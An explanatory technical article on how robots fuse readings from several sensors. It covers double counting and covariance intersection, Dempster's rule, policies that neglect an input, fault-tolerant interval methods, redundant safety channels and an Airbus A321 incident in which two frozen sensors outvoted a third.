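Movellan and Mineiro point out in *Bayesian Robustification for Audio Visual Fusion* that no rule makes fewer errors than the standard one if its sensor models are correct and the sensors' errors are independent. The models here came from clean recordings and don't represent a covered mouth, so when a patch covers the speaker's mouth, the system treats the patch's effect as evidence about which word the person spoke.

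### Counting the same information twice

A fused estimate can also go wrong when every sensor works as designed. *State Estimation* (2026) describes the simplest case, in which a robot fuses an estimate with a copy of that estimate. Suppose two programs both pass on the camera's reading of 10.0 mm, with its variance of 4, and the controller treats these as readings from separate sensors. The average is still 10.0 mm, but the stated variance drops to 2 even though the second reading adds no information.

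Copies arise easily when robots share their results. *State Estimation* describes two robots that take turns sending each other their current estimates and fuse each one as if it were new information. If both start with independent estimates of variance 1 mm², the first message reduces the receiver's variance to 1/2, the second reduces the other robot's to 1/3, and the next two give 1/5 and 1/8. After ten messages the stated variance is 1/144, a standard deviation of 0.08 mm. The robots still have only two measurements between them, which cannot give a standard deviation below 0.71 mm.

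So far only the stated confidence is badly wrong. The overconfidence harms the position estimate when new readings arrive, because the Kalman filter's gain depends on the stated variance. With P = 1/144 and a new reading of variance 1, the gain is about 0.007, so a reading 3 mm away from the current estimate moves it by only 0.02 mm. If both original measurements were poor, the robot will keep their error through many good readings. *State Estimation* treats overconfidence as worse than excessive caution because later readings can improve even a useless estimate with infinite variance, but can never change one with zero variance.

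Sensors that share only part of their error cause a milder version of the problem. If the camera and the probe are both mounted on the robot's wrist, any error in the wrist's recorded position shifts both readings. Let ρ be the correlation between the two sensors' errors. With the usual weights of 0.2 and 0.8, the true variance of the fused position is 0.8 + 0.64ρ, which exceeds the probe's variance of 1 when ρ is above about 0.31. With perfectly correlated errors, the true standard deviation is 1.2 mm, but the stated one is still 0.89 mm.

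Engineers can include the correlation in the formula if they know it, but often they don't know it. Gammelli and colleagues mention networks without a central computer, robots that combine the outputs of separate filters, and robots that reuse an old map. In such cases, engineers may be unable to reconstruct which measurements went into which estimate.

Simon Julier and Jeffrey Uhlmann published a widely used solution, covariance intersection, in 1997. For two estimates x_A and x_B with variances P_A and P_B, *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* (2026) gives it as

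1/P = ω/P_A + (1 − ω)/P_B

x = P × (ω x_A/P_A + (1 − ω) x_B/P_B)

where ω is a number between 0 and 1. For positions with several coordinates, the variances become covariance matrices. The ordinary rule adds the two inverse variances in full, while this one takes a weighted average of them. Fusing an estimate with its own copy now leaves the variance unchanged for every ω, as it should. Engineers usually choose the ω that makes the resulting uncertainty smallest, measured for example by the sum of the variances along all coordinates.

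Covariance intersection guarantees a consistent result for any correlation between the inputs' errors. *Low-Dimensional Topology of Information Fusion* (Moskovich and Carmi, 2014) defines a consistent estimate as one whose stated variance is at least as large as its true error variance. The guarantee holds only if both inputs are consistent, so it does not protect the robot when its camera misidentifies a scratch as the hole.

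Covariance intersection gives up much of the benefit of fusion when the errors are independent. For a single coordinate, it gives up all of it. With variances of 4 and 1, the smallest possible P is 1, at ω = 0, which means using the probe and ignoring the camera. The method becomes useful when each sensor is better in a different direction. Suppose one camera locates the hole with variance 1 from left to right and 4 from front to back, and a second camera has the reverse. With ω = ½, covariance intersection gives a variance of 1.6 in both directions. The sum of 3.2 is better than the 5 that either camera achieves alone, but if the errors were known to be independent, a variance of 0.8 in each direction would be justified.

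Reinhardt, Noack and colleagues proved in *Minimum Covariance Bounds for the Fusion under Unknown Correlations* that when the correlation between two estimates is completely unknown, no method can give a tighter guarantee than covariance intersection. For three or more estimates, it is not necessarily the best choice.

### Normalising away a conflict

Some robots combine degrees of belief instead of measurements. One framework for this, Dempster–Shafer theory, lets a source assign part of its belief to a set of options. A detector that detects a fault but can't identify it might assign 0.6 to "jammed or misaligned" without dividing the 0.6 between the two.

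Dezert, Tchamova and Han, in *A Real Z-box Experiment for Testing Zadeh's Example*, set out the theory's standard combination method, Dempster's rule. If m₁ and m₂ are the beliefs from two sources, the combined belief in X is

m(X) = (1/(1 − K)) × Σ m₁(A) m₂(B), summed over all A and B whose common part is X

The rule multiplies each belief from the first source by each belief from the second and assigns the product to the options the two beliefs have in common. The products of beliefs with no options in common add up to K, the conflict. The rule discards these products and normalises the rest, dividing them by 1 − K so that they add up to 1.

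Lotfi Zadeh, the founder of fuzzy logic, showed in 1979 what this can lead to. In his example, two doctors examine a patient. The first assigns 0.99 to meningitis, and the second assigns 0.99 to concussion. Both assign the remaining 0.01 to a brain tumour.

| First doctor | Second doctor | Product | In common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meningitis, 0.99 | Concussion, 0.99 | 0.9801 | Nothing |
| Meningitis, 0.99 | Tumour, 0.01 | 0.0099 | Nothing |
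| Tumour, 0.01 | Concussion, 0.99 | 0.0099 | Nothing |
| Tumour, 0.01 | Tumour, 0.01 | 0.0001 | Tumour |

The conflict K is 0.9999, so the rule divides the remaining 0.0001 by 0.0001. The combined belief in a tumour is therefore 1, even though both doctors considered it very unlikely. The output would be the same if both doctors had been certain of a tumour. K differs between the two cases, but the normalised output does not include it.

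*An introduction to DSmT* (2009), which presents a rival theory, notes that the combined belief in a tumour in this example is 1 for any positive values the two doctors assign to it, because the numerator and denominator are the same product. The result would still be 1 if one doctor put the chance of a tumour at one in two and the other at one in a million.

Multiplying ordinary probabilities and normalising gives the same answer as Dempster's rule when the three diseases are equally common beforehand, so the problem is not specific to that rule. It arises because each doctor gives the other's preferred diagnosis a probability of zero. Suppose each instead gives it a probability of 0.001 and lowers the probability of their own preferred diagnosis to 0.989. The combined probability of a tumour then falls from 100% to just under 5%, with meningitis and concussion at about 48% each.

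This supports the main defence of the rule, which Rolf Haenni made in 2005. He argued that the strange answer comes from a poor model of the situation, not from a fault in the rule. If both doctors are completely reliable and an assigned zero means "impossible", a tumour is the only diagnosis left. Someone who finds that absurd probably doesn't believe that both doctors are completely reliable, and should put that doubt into the model. *Modeling Partially Reliable Information Sources* (Haenni and Hartmann, 2005) develops a general way to do this within the theory. A simple version treats each doctor as reliable with probability 0.9 and assigns the other 0.1 to "any of the three diagnoses". Dempster's rule then gives the tumour a belief of only about 0.01.

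*Zadeh Example*, a worked example for a statistics package, changes the model in another way. Because the first doctor considered only meningitis and a tumour, and the second only concussion and a tumour, the example treats these as separate sets of options and assumes that at least one doctor's diagnosis is correct. This gives a belief of 0.98 in "meningitis or concussion" and 0.0001 in a tumour.

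Critics reply in *DSmT* that Haenni solved a modified problem rather than the original. Other defenders recommend checking how much the sources conflict before trusting the result, or reducing the weight of doubtful sources in advance. *Infinite classes of counter-examples to the Dempster's rule of combination* accepts the first recommendation as trivially true, but objects that no theory determines how much conflict is too much. It objects to the second because people tend to reduce the weights only after seeing an answer they dislike.

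The problem can also arise without high conflict. In another example from Dezert and colleagues, the first doctor assigns 0.6 to meningitis and 0.4 to "meningitis or concussion". The second might assign 0.7 to a tumour, 0.2 to "meningitis or concussion" and 0.1 to "any of the three". The combined beliefs are exactly the first doctor's. The first doctor has ruled out a tumour, so the rule discards the second doctor's main finding, and the rest of that opinion does not help to separate meningitis from concussion. This is again defensible if the first doctor is infallible. But the output would be the same if the second doctor assigned 0.1 or 0.8 to a tumour instead of 0.7.

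Dezert and colleagues also designed an electrical circuit to test Zadeh's example. One sub-circuit feeds three lamps in the proportions 0.9, 0 and 0.1, and the other feeds them in the proportions 0, 0.9 and 0.1. With both switched on, the lamps receive 45%, 45% and 10% of the current, which the researchers regard as a refutation of Dempster's rule. The circuit produces an average by construction because it adds the two currents, so it is weak evidence about what a person should conclude from two conflicting experts.

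Haenni's argument is logically stronger, but it is of limited help to an engineer. The rule gives sensible answers if the model includes the possibility that a source is wrong. If the engineer leaves out that possibility, the output shows no sign of the mistake, so a robot that uses the rule should at least report K along with the combined belief.

### A trained policy that neglects one input

Feature-level fusion uses no fixed formula, so a network could learn to ignore a sensor that does not help, but it may instead learn to ignore a useful one.

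In *When would Vision-Proprioception Policies Fail in Robotic Manipulation?*, Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026) studied robots that combine camera images with proprioception, the robot's own measurements of its gripper's position, orientation and opening width. Earlier results had conflicted. The robot model HPT worked better with both inputs, while the team behind another model, Octo, found that policies with proprioception generally seemed worse than those with vision alone.

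Lu and colleagues trained policies to imitate demonstrations of eight simulated tasks, using 100 demonstrations for each of the five simpler tasks and 500 for each of the other three. One policy received only images. Another also received proprioception, which it concatenated with the image features. The gripper started from the same position in every test, while the object's position varied at random. The table shows the percentage of successful attempts, averaged over five training runs. The last column is for a modified training method called GAP.

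| Task | Vision only | Vision and proprioception | Both, trained with GAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick and place | 91.8 | 78.4 | 94.2 |
| Assembly | 82.6 | 74.6 | 94.2 |
| Disassembly | 84.4 | 79.6 | 91.4 |
| Pushing an object behind a wall | 63.2 | 54.4 | 73.6 |
| Bin picking | 63.2 | 48.8 | 70.4 |
| Putting a hammer in a drawer | 85.8 | 78.6 | 91.0 |
| Stacking | 65.8 | 54.6 | 77.6 |
| Threading a pin | 43.6 | 33.2 | 53.0 |
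| Average | 72.6 | 62.8 | 80.7 |

Adding proprioception lowered the success rate on all eight tasks, by between 5 and 15 points. Results were similar on real robots. Over six tasks with 20 attempts each, vision-only policies succeeded 76 times, those with concatenated inputs 52 times and those trained with GAP 99 times.

The researchers attribute this to how the network learns. Training repeatedly adjusts both encoders to reduce the gap between the predicted and the demonstrated movement. When the gripper closes, only a few pixels change in the image, but the number for the gripper's opening changes directly. The network therefore learns first to predict movements from the seven proprioceptive numbers. This removes most of the error, so the vision encoder receives only small adjustments and learns poorly. Because proprioception contains no information about where the object is, the policy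 works while the gripper continues a movement but fails when it has to find something.

Two further experiments support this. In the first, the vision-only policy performed the assembly task, but for ten time steps the researchers substituted the movements chosen by the fused policy. This made little difference during steady motion but clearly reduced success when the robot had to locate the base or join the parts. In the second, they took the vision encoder out of the fused policy, froze it and trained a new network to choose movements from its features alone. This reached 61% on assembly, compared with 74% for the encoder from a policy trained with GAP. The experiments show that the fused policy's vision was weak at the points where the task required it. They do not rule out the explanations other researchers had given, which were overfitting or a network that wrongly treats the robot's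 current state as the cause of its next movement.

GAP (Gradient Adjustment with Phase-guidance) changes only the training. A small network first estimates from the demonstrations how likely each moment is to be a transition between movements. During the first half of training, GAP then reduces the updates to the proprioceptive encoder, most strongly around transitions, which leaves more of the error for the vision encoder to correct. The resulting policies receive the same inputs as the concatenated ones, so their higher scores show that proprioception contained useful information that ordinary training had failed to exploit. GAP does need tuning, because when the strength of the reduction was badly chosen, or the reduction lasted for 90% of training, success on assembly was only 70% to 77%, about the same as with plain concatenation.

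The way the features are combined also matters, but none of the standard methods reliably avoided doing worse than vision alone. Lu and colleagues tried adding the features together and using FiLM. Both beat vision alone by a wide margin on assembly, and FiLM was slightly ahead on pushing behind a wall. Averaged over the eight tasks, however, both were at least 7 points below vision alone, and on disassembly FiLM reached only 47%, compared with 85% for vision alone. Each policy was trained for a single type of robot, so it is unclear whether data from many robots would change the result.

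Adding a force signal can similarly make results worse, but for a different reason. *Learning When to See and When to Feel* tests a real arm that measures the torque, or twisting force, in its joints. In one task, the robot had to put a water bottle on one of two plates depending on whether it was full or empty, although full and empty bottles looked the same. Vision alone succeeded in 8 of 20 attempts, and concatenating the torque features lowered this to 3. The vision-only policy showed no real skill, since it placed 8 of 10 empty bottles correctly and none of the full ones. But the fused policy had the information it needed and still placed only 1 of 10 empty bottles correctly.

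The researchers attribute this mainly to the torque readings taken while the arm moves freely. These readings contain noise and the effects of the arm's own inertia, and a few hundred demonstrations are too few for the robot to learn to ignore them. Replacing the torque features with a constant until the robot touches something raised the score to 14 of 20. On another task, opening a lid that tolerates an inaccurate grip, plain concatenation succeeded in 12 of 20 attempts and vision alone in 7. With so few attempts, the smaller differences may be due to chance.

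### Which failures occur at which level?

Unlimited influence by one sensor is mainly a problem in early fusion and in decision-level fusion with soft scores. Movellan and Mineiro's recogniser is of the second kind, because its audio and video modules score every word separately before the system adds the scores. Hard verdicts limit how far one sensor can move the result. In the earlier jam example, a flag from the force detector adds 2.94 to the log odds no matter how extreme the reading is.

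Double counting can happen at every level of fusion, because any two inputs may come from the same measurement. Correlated yes-or-no verdicts similarly distort a vote. Covariance intersection applies to estimates with stated variances, so it suits early fusion and the merging of separate position estimates. A feature-level network can learn to allow for shared errors that occur in its training data, but it has no protection against new ones.

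Hidden conflict in Dempster's rule is a problem of decision-level fusion, because the rule takes finished beliefs as inputs. Labels vary here too, and *Multi-Sensor Data and Knowledge Fusion* (Beddar-Wiesing and Bieshaar, 2020) lists the rule under data and information fusion.

Feature-level fusion is prone to neglecting one input because its encoders learn together from a shared error. Detectors trained separately cannot hold back one another's learning. A network trained to combine their scores may still rely too heavily on one detector and neglect another, but the neglected detector still works as trained, and an engineer can test it on its own.

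## How do robots handle a sensor that disagrees?

When two sensors disagree by more than their normal errors can explain, a robot can ignore one, give it less weight, report a wider range of possible values, or stop. Industrial machines often stop without determining which sensor is right. Each response relies on some assumption about how sensors fail. The methods below start with those that need a full model of each sensor's errors and end with those that need only a limit on the number of faulty sensors.

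### Testing a reading against its expected error

In the earlier example, glare made the camera read 2.0 mm while the force probe read 13.0 mm. Their errors have standard deviations of 2 mm and 1 mm, so if both sensors worked properly, the gap between their readings would have a standard deviation of √(2² + 1²) = 2.24 mm. The 11 mm gap is 4.9 standard deviations. Normally distributed errors would produce a gap this large about once in a million pairs of readings, so a fault is a far better explanation. Engineers often reject pairs whose gap exceeds three standard deviations, here 6.7 mm, which also rejects about one good pair in 370.

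The gap between the readings does not by itself show which sensor is wrong, but a Kalman filter can compare each reading with a prediction. Suppose earlier readings put the hole at 12.4 mm, with a variance P of 0.8. New readings should then fall around that prediction with a standard deviation of √(P + R), where R is the sensor's variance. The camera's 2.0 mm is 4.7 standard deviations from the prediction and the probe's 13.0 mm is less than half a standard deviation away, so the filter discards the camera's reading and uses the probe's.

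This test misses errors of moderate size. A constant camera error above about 2.2 mm makes the fused position less accurate than the probe's alone, but a camera with a constant error of 4 mm would pass the three-standard-deviation test against the probe about 89% of the time. A stricter limit would catch more of these errors but also discard more good readings.

The prediction can also be wrong. In the earlier example, the two robots that kept exchanging estimates ended up with a stated variance of 1/144. If their estimate were 5 mm off, the test would reject about 98% of correct readings from a sensor with a standard deviation of 1 mm, and the error would persist. So a long run of rejections may mean that the filter needs resetting, not that the sensor is broken.

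### Reducing the influence of distant readings

Movellan and Mineiro designed their corrected rule for cases where a sensor's usual noise level no longer applies. The standard rule divides each squared distance by a fixed σ². The corrected rule estimates σ again from the current reading, separately for each possible answer, and uses the value that makes the reading most likely. For a reading of N numbers at distance d from a word's prototype, that value is d/√N. Substituting it into the normal distribution replaces the squared distances with their logarithms, so if all words are equally common, the system picks the word that minimises

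Nₐ log ‖xₐ − μₐ(w)‖² + Nᵥ log ‖xᵥ − μᵥ(w)‖²

The video reading's influence is now 2Nᵥ/d, which shrinks with distance, whereas under the standard rule it grew. When a reading is far from every prototype, its distances to them also differ by only a small proportion, so it hardly affects the choice.

The table applies this idea to the choice between holes at 10 mm and 14 mm. With only one number per sensor, a reading exactly on a hole would imply no noise and therefore unlimited evidence, so the last column uses a slightly modified rule that keeps each sensor's noise at or above its usual level. Positive numbers favour the hole at 10 mm.

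| Reading | Standard rule | Noise estimated again |
|---|---|---|
| Probe reads 13.5 mm | −6 | −1.6 |
| Camera reads 10.0 mm | +2 | +1.2 |
| Camera reads 2.0 mm | +10 | +0.4 |

When the camera reads 2.0 mm, the total is now −1.2 and the robot correctly follows the probe. However, the change also weakens the probe's evidence from −6 to −1.6, although nothing is wrong with the probe.

With clean audio and the grey patch covering the whole image, the corrected rule in Movellan and Mineiro's speech recogniser identified 93.8% of the digits, compared with 61.5% under the standard rule and 95.8% for audio alone. When the video was also clean, the corrected rule scored 97.9%, about a point below the standard rule.

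Movellan and Mineiro conclude that the corrected rule does not suffer from catastrophic fusion, but their results include exceptions when the audio is bad. With the speech drowned out and 20% of the image covered, the corrected rule identified 41.7% of the digits, while video alone identified 62.5%. The rule also does not protect against a false reading that looks normal. For example, if the scratch that fools the camera is at 10 mm, the camera's reading will count in full.

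### Discarding a sensor and filling the gap

A camera image has no single expected value to test against, so *Detect, Reject, Correct* (Lee, Tan and colleagues, 2020) trains a neural network to recognise corrupted inputs. The paper's simulated robot inserts a square peg with 1 mm of clearance, using a colour image, a depth image, a force sensor and the position and velocity of its hand.

Each sensor's encoder estimates 128 features and the variance of each estimate. The network combines the estimates by giving more weight to those with lower variance, much like an inverse-variance average, so it can still calculate a result when one sensor is missing. It also reconstructs the original inputs from the combined features. Because it was trained on normal data, it reconstructs unusual inputs badly, and a large reconstruction error marks an input as corrupted. If the errors for several inputs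 exceed their limits, the robot discards only the input whose error is most unusual.

The robot then has to manage without the discarded input. To prepare it, the researchers left out one input at each training step and penalised the difference between the resulting features and those from the full set. They later corrupted the images with black boxes, rotations and lighting changes; the depth data with boxes and rotations; and the force data with zeros or random noise. The table shows the success rate averaged over three policies, with 50 attempts each. With normal inputs, the rate was 96.7%.

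| Corrupted input | Robot keeps using it | Robot discards it |
|---|---|---|
| Colour image | 29.3% | 80.7% |
| Depth image | 0.7% | 82.0% |
| Force | 81.3% | 78.0% |

Discarding corrupted images or depth data helped a lot, but discarding corrupted force data did not. Lee, Tan and colleagues suggest that the policy may ignore force. That can't be the whole explanation, because corrupting the force data lowered the success rate by 15 points. Force data was also valuable as a backup, since a version trained without it succeeded only 44.7% of the time after discarding corrupted depth data.

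A robot that detects a corrupted input must also be able to work without it. A network trained without the penalty still detected corrupted images almost as well, but discarding them lowered the success rate from 28.0% to 0.7%, because the policy had never learned to use features calculated from the remaining sensors. The researchers tested the full method with only one sensor corrupted at a time and assumed that the hand's position and velocity were always correct.

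### Selecting sensors that agree

A robot can compare its sensors with one another instead of modelling normal data. Lanegger, Oleynikova and colleagues (2023), in *To Fuse or Not to Fuse*, did this on flying robots that work close to walls and bridges. Their indoor robot located itself with a camera system, a lidar and a surveying instrument that tracked a prism on the robot. Each uses its own coordinates, so the method converts their measurements into velocities of the same point on the robot and compares every pair over the last second of data.

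With three or more sensors, a faulty one disagrees with all the others while the others still agree with each other. The robot excludes any such sensor, finds the two that agree best and uses one of them. In an indoor test with artificial noise, drift and dropouts, this gave much smaller errors than fusing all the sensors, even though the researchers gave the fusion method the true alignment between two coordinate systems, which it could not have estimated accurately itself.

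When only two sensors remain and they disagree, there is no majority, so the robot uses one of them to estimate its position and checks whether both sensors agree with that estimate. If it chose the good sensor, only the bad one diverges from the estimate, but if it chose the bad sensor, the estimate becomes corrupted until neither sensor agrees with it. This works only if the robot keeps using one sensor long enough. Lanegger and colleagues found that if the limit on disagreement is too strict, the robot keeps switching between the good and the bad sensor, and its estimate becomes too noisy to show which is which.

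The right limit also varied between flights. The researchers used 0.1 metres per second indoors and on a flight out of a damaged building. On the flight out of the building, the robot briefly returned to satellite positioning when the signal recovered, then rejected it again because such a low limit was sensitive to noise. The researchers raised the limit to 0.3 metres per second for a flight under a bridge, where vibration was stronger.

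A gentler version gives a sensor less weight the more it disagrees with the others. *Multi-Sensor Conflict Measurement and Information Fusion* (Wei, Ball and Anderson, 2018) represents each sensor's recent output as an interval and measures how little the intervals overlap. When the researchers artificially corrupted one of four pairs of cameras, this method tracked an object more accurately than a plain average. But they warn that measuring disagreement cannot show whether the majority is right.

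Another problem is that the method gives the most precise sensor the lowest weight in their own worked example. Four sensors report the intervals 0 to 10, 2 to 8, 3 to 7 and 4 to 6. All four are compatible, since each interval contains the next. But the last sensor gets a weight of 0.22, because its narrow interval overlaps least with the others and the method counts that as conflict.

### Marzullo's interval method

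*Tolerating Failures of Continuous-Valued Sensors* (Marzullo, 1990) uses intervals instead of probabilities. Each sensor reports an interval that must contain the true value if the sensor is working. The engineer chooses f, the largest number of the n sensors that may be faulty at once. At least n − f intervals contain the true value, so any point that fewer intervals cover cannot be correct. The combined interval runs from the smallest to the largest point that at least n − f intervals cover.

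Suppose three sensors place the hole at [8, 12], [11, 13] and [14, 15] mm, and at most one is faulty. The true position must then lie in at least two of the intervals, which is only possible between 11 and 12 mm. The third interval does not overlap this range, so that sensor must be faulty. Averaging the three midpoints would give 12.2 mm, which is outside the range.

To find the answer, a program sorts all the endpoints and goes through them from left to right, adding one to a count when an interval begins and subtracting one when an interval ends. The lower end of the answer is the first point where the count reaches n − f, and the upper end is the last point where the count is at least n − f.

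If no more than f sensors are faulty, the answer always contains the true value, however wrong the faulty readings are. *Formal Verification of Marzullo's Sensor Fusion Interval* (Rushby, 2002) gives a computer-checked proof of this. The answer may still be too wide to be useful. It is guaranteed to be no wider than some correct sensor's interval only if fewer than a third of the sensors are faulty, so tolerating one fault takes four sensors. Three are enough if the robot can recognise an implausibly wide interval.

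With three sensors, the robot often can't tell which one is faulty. If the third interval is [12.5, 15] instead, the regions [11, 12] and [12.5, 13] each lie in two intervals, and the method returns everything from 11 to 13. The first and third sensors can't both be right, but either could be the faulty one. Marzullo proved that when none of three sensors can be identified as faulty, the answer can't be narrower than the narrowest input interval. He recommends using more than the minimum of three, because with four or more sensors, at most one of them faulty, the answer can be more precise than any single sensor.

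Small changes in a reading can also make the answer jump. The answer is [11, 12] if the third interval begins at 13.01 mm, but [11, 13] if it begins at 13.00 mm. Rushby generally prefers a later method by Schmid and Schossmaier, in which small changes in the readings cause only small changes in the answer. Their method takes the range from the (f + 1)th largest lower end to the (f + 1)th smallest upper end, which is [11, 13] in both cases.

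### The Brooks–Iyengar extension

A robot often needs one position to aim for, and the middle of Marzullo's interval ignores how many sensors support each part of it. The Brooks–Iyengar algorithm keeps the interval and adds a weighted average. Ao, Wang and colleagues (2015), in *On Precision Bound of Distributed Fault-Tolerant Sensor Fusion Algorithms*, give an example with five sensors, of which at most one is faulty:

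[0, 3.2], [0.8, 2.8], [1.4, 4.6], [1.5, 4.5], [2.7, 6.7]

The algorithm keeps every segment that at least four intervals cover and weights its midpoint by the number of intervals.

| Segment | Midpoint | Intervals that cover it |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 to 2.7 | 2.10 | 4 |
| 2.7 to 2.8 | 2.75 | 5 |
| 2.8 to 3.2 | 3.00 | 4 |

The estimate is (4 × 2.10 + 5 × 2.75 + 4 × 3.00)/13 = 2.63, and the interval is [1.5, 3.2]. The weights don't depend on segment length, so the tiny middle segment counts more than either of the others. The estimate is a reasonable compromise but not the most probable position.

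The average helps most when several robots each calculate their own answer. A faulty sensor might send a different reading to each robot, so that even working robots disagree. Ao and colleagues show that the upper bound on this disagreement is smaller for Brooks–Iyengar than for Marzullo's method. It is about 31% smaller with five sensors and one fault, but only 12% smaller with ten sensors and three faults. Both methods give the same interval that must contain the true value.

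Using so little information about the sensors makes the interval methods less accurate. In *Optimal Fault-Tolerant Data Fusion in Sensor Networks*, Temprana Alonso, Shirani and Iyengar (2022) simulated ten sensors, of which between one and seven returned readings unrelated to the true value. Both interval methods did well as long as no more than a third of the sensors were faulty. A method that used the exact probabilities in the simulation had smaller average errors, but a robot's engineers rarely know those probabilities.

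### Two channels and a safe stop

Marzullo also points out that uncertain readings can change what a machine should do. If a relief valve must open above a certain pressure, and the sensors give only a range, the safe rule is to open it when any value in the range is above that limit. The valve will sometimes open unnecessarily, but the vessel won't explode. Similar reasoning applies in industrial machine safety when sensors disagree.

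Suppose a robot works behind a guard door and must stop when someone opens it. Two switches monitor the door, each with its own wiring and its own means of cutting power to the motors, so either can stop the robot. The controller also compares the two switches. If one still indicates a closed door shortly after the other indicates an open one, the controller stops the robot without needing to work out which switch is right, and prevents a restart until someone has found the fault.

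Three standards cover much of this work. ISO 10218 (revised in 2025) sets safety requirements for industrial robots, ISO 13849-1 (2023) covers the safety-related parts of machine controls, and IEC 61508 (2010) covers electronic safety systems more generally. ISO 13849-1 sorts designs into categories. In category 3, no single fault may disable the safety function. Category 4 also requires the system to detect a single fault by the next time the function is needed or, if that is impossible, to keep working as further faults accumulate.

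Comparing the channels matters because a hidden fault removes the benefit of having two. If one switch sticks in the "closed" position and nobody notices, the robot depends entirely on the other switch.

Stopping on any signal also causes needless stops, so some plants use three channels and stop only when at least two signal a stop. Suppose each channel misses one needed stop in 1,000 and signals a needless stop on one day in 100. If the channels fail independently, the options compare as follows.

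| Arrangement | Missed demands | Days with a needless stop |
|---|---|---|
| One channel | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Either of two can stop the robot | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 50 |
| Two out of three must agree | 3 in 1,000,000 | 3 in 10,000 |

Requiring two of three channels to trigger a stop is slightly less safe than letting either of two trigger it, but it causes far fewer needless stops. It also lets the machine keep running while someone repairs a faulty channel.

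### The allowance for common causes

The one-in-a-million figure assumes that the two channels fail independently, but no real pair of channels is fully independent. A power surge, a flood, a wrong calibration or a design mistake can disable both at once. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, and IEC 61508 accounts for it with a beta factor, the share of one channel's failures that also affect the other.

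Suppose each channel fails once in 1,000 demands and 5% of these failures have a shared cause. The pair fails if a shared cause occurs or if both channels fail separately:

shared causes: 0.05 × 0.001 = 0.00005

separate failures: (0.95 × 0.001)² ≈ 0.0000009

The pair's total failure probability is about 0.000051, or one failure in 20,000 demands. This makes the pair 20 times as reliable as one channel, rather than 1,000 times. Shared causes account for about 98% of the pair's failures.

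Adding a third identical channel would hardly help, because a cause that disables two would probably disable the third. Reducing the shared causes helps far more. If their share of failures fell from 5% to 1%, the pair would fail about once in 91,000 demands. Engineers therefore separate the cables, use different kinds of sensor and protect the sensors from dirt and heat that could affect both. ISO 13849-1 scores such measures on a checklist and requires at least 65 points out of 100.

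The beta factor is uncertain. IEC 61508 suggests values from 1% to 10% for sensors, depending on the design, but joint failures are too rare for most manufacturers to measure their rate on their own equipment. In this example, raising the beta factor from 1% to 10% increases the pair's failure rate about ninefold.

### Two frozen sensors outvote a third

An aircraft can't stop in mid-air when its sensors disagree, so its computers have to choose which ones to use. On 5 November 2014, the computers on a Lufthansa Airbus A321 with 109 people on board chose the wrong ones, according to the *Interim Report* (2015) by the BFU, Germany's air accident investigation agency.

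The aircraft had three sensors for angle of attack, the angle at which air meets the wings. Each sensor is a small vane that turns with the airflow. If the angle becomes too large, the wings lose lift, so the flight computers push the nose down when the angle reaches a limit. About eight minutes after take-off from Bilbao, at an outside temperature of −35 °C, the vanes of sensors 1 and 2 froze at almost the same angle, so the computers received a constant value of about 4.5° from them.

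The computers compared each sensor with the average of all three and rejected any that differed too much. As long as sensors 1 and 2 both passed, the computers used only those two for further calculations. At first all three passed. The limit for the angle decreases as the aircraft flies faster, and by the time the co-pilot switched off the autopilot, it had fallen to 4.2°. The frozen value was now above the limit, so the computers pushed the nose down, and the aircraft was soon descending at 4,000 feet per minute.

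About a minute after the nose-down command began, the computers rejected sensor 3, the only one that had not frozen, because it differed too much from the other two. This removed the remaining evidence against the frozen sensors, but it did not cause the descent, because the computers were already using only those two. The captain stopped the descent at about 27,000 feet and then had to keep pulling back on the control stick to hold altitude.

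The vote also misled the technicians on the ground. A fault message named sensor 3, so they suggested checking the readings and, if necessary, switching off its data unit. The crew did so, without effect. The technicians then noticed from the readings that sensors 1 and 2 might be frozen. Almost an hour after the descent, the crew switched off the data unit for sensor 2. With only one accepted unit left, the flight computers changed to a mode without this protection, and the aircraft flew normally again and landed safely.

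Other voting rules would have failed too. The median of the three readings would have been a frozen value unless sensor 3's reading fell between the other two. Marzullo's method, set to tolerate one fault, would have favoured the two sensors that agreed, because its guarantee does not cover two faults. Checking each sensor over time might have worked better, since a reading that stays exactly constant while an aircraft climbs and turns is suspicious even if another sensor agrees with it.

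The BFU and the manufacturer found no contamination, damage or defect that would explain the blocked vanes. The shared cause is clearer in the 2008 crash of an A320 near Perpignan, France. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, water entered sensors 1 and 2 when the aircraft was rinsed three days before the crash, and froze during the flight.

After the A321 incident, Airbus told crews to switch off two of the three data units if the problem recurred, and the European aviation regulator made the procedure mandatory the next day. The BFU also obtained analyses of how often individual sensors had returned wrong constant values on earlier flights, to help estimate the chance of a repeat. Squaring such a rate would not give the chance of two sensors freezing together, because sensors in the same cold, wet air do not freeze independently.

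## When does a combination beat its best member?

The A321's computers would have done better with sensor 3 alone, but nobody could have known that before the flight. A designer can only ask whether a combination will beat its best member on average. This test is stricter than beating the average member, and more useful, because a designer who knows which member is best could use it alone and avoid paying for the others. The answer depends on how unequal the members are, how strongly their errors correlate and how the rule weights each member.

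### Averaging two estimates equally

Take two estimates without any constant error. Let σ₁ be the standard deviation of the better one, σ₂ that of the worse one and ρ the correlation between their errors. Their equal average has the variance

(σ₁² + σ₂² + 2ρσ₁σ₂)/4

The average is worse than the better estimate alone when this exceeds σ₁², which means when

σ₂² + 2ρσ₁σ₂ > 3σ₁²

With independent errors, ρ is 0 and the break-even point is σ₂ = √3 × σ₁, or about 1.73σ₁. In the earlier example, the force probe has a standard deviation of 1 mm and the camera has one of 2 mm, which is beyond that point. Their equal average has a standard deviation of 1.12 mm, so the robot would do better to use the probe alone.

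Correlation lowers the break-even ratio σ₂/σ₁ to 1.30 at ρ = 0.5 and to 1.05 at ρ = 0.9. Adding independent members raises it. If one estimate has standard deviation σ₁ and the other n − 1 all have σ₂, the equal average is worse than the best member only when σ₂ exceeds √(n + 1) × σ₁, which is twice σ₁ for three estimates and three times σ₁ for eight.

### The best weights can be negative

Unequal weights can do better. Nisius (2014), in *On the combination of correlated estimates of a physics observable*, derives them for two correlated estimates by writing the variance of the combination as a function of the worse estimate's weight w and setting the derivative to zero. The better estimate gets the weight 1 − w, and the result is

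w = (σ₁² − ρσ₁σ₂) / (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂)

combined variance = σ₁²σ₂²(1 − ρ²) / (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂)

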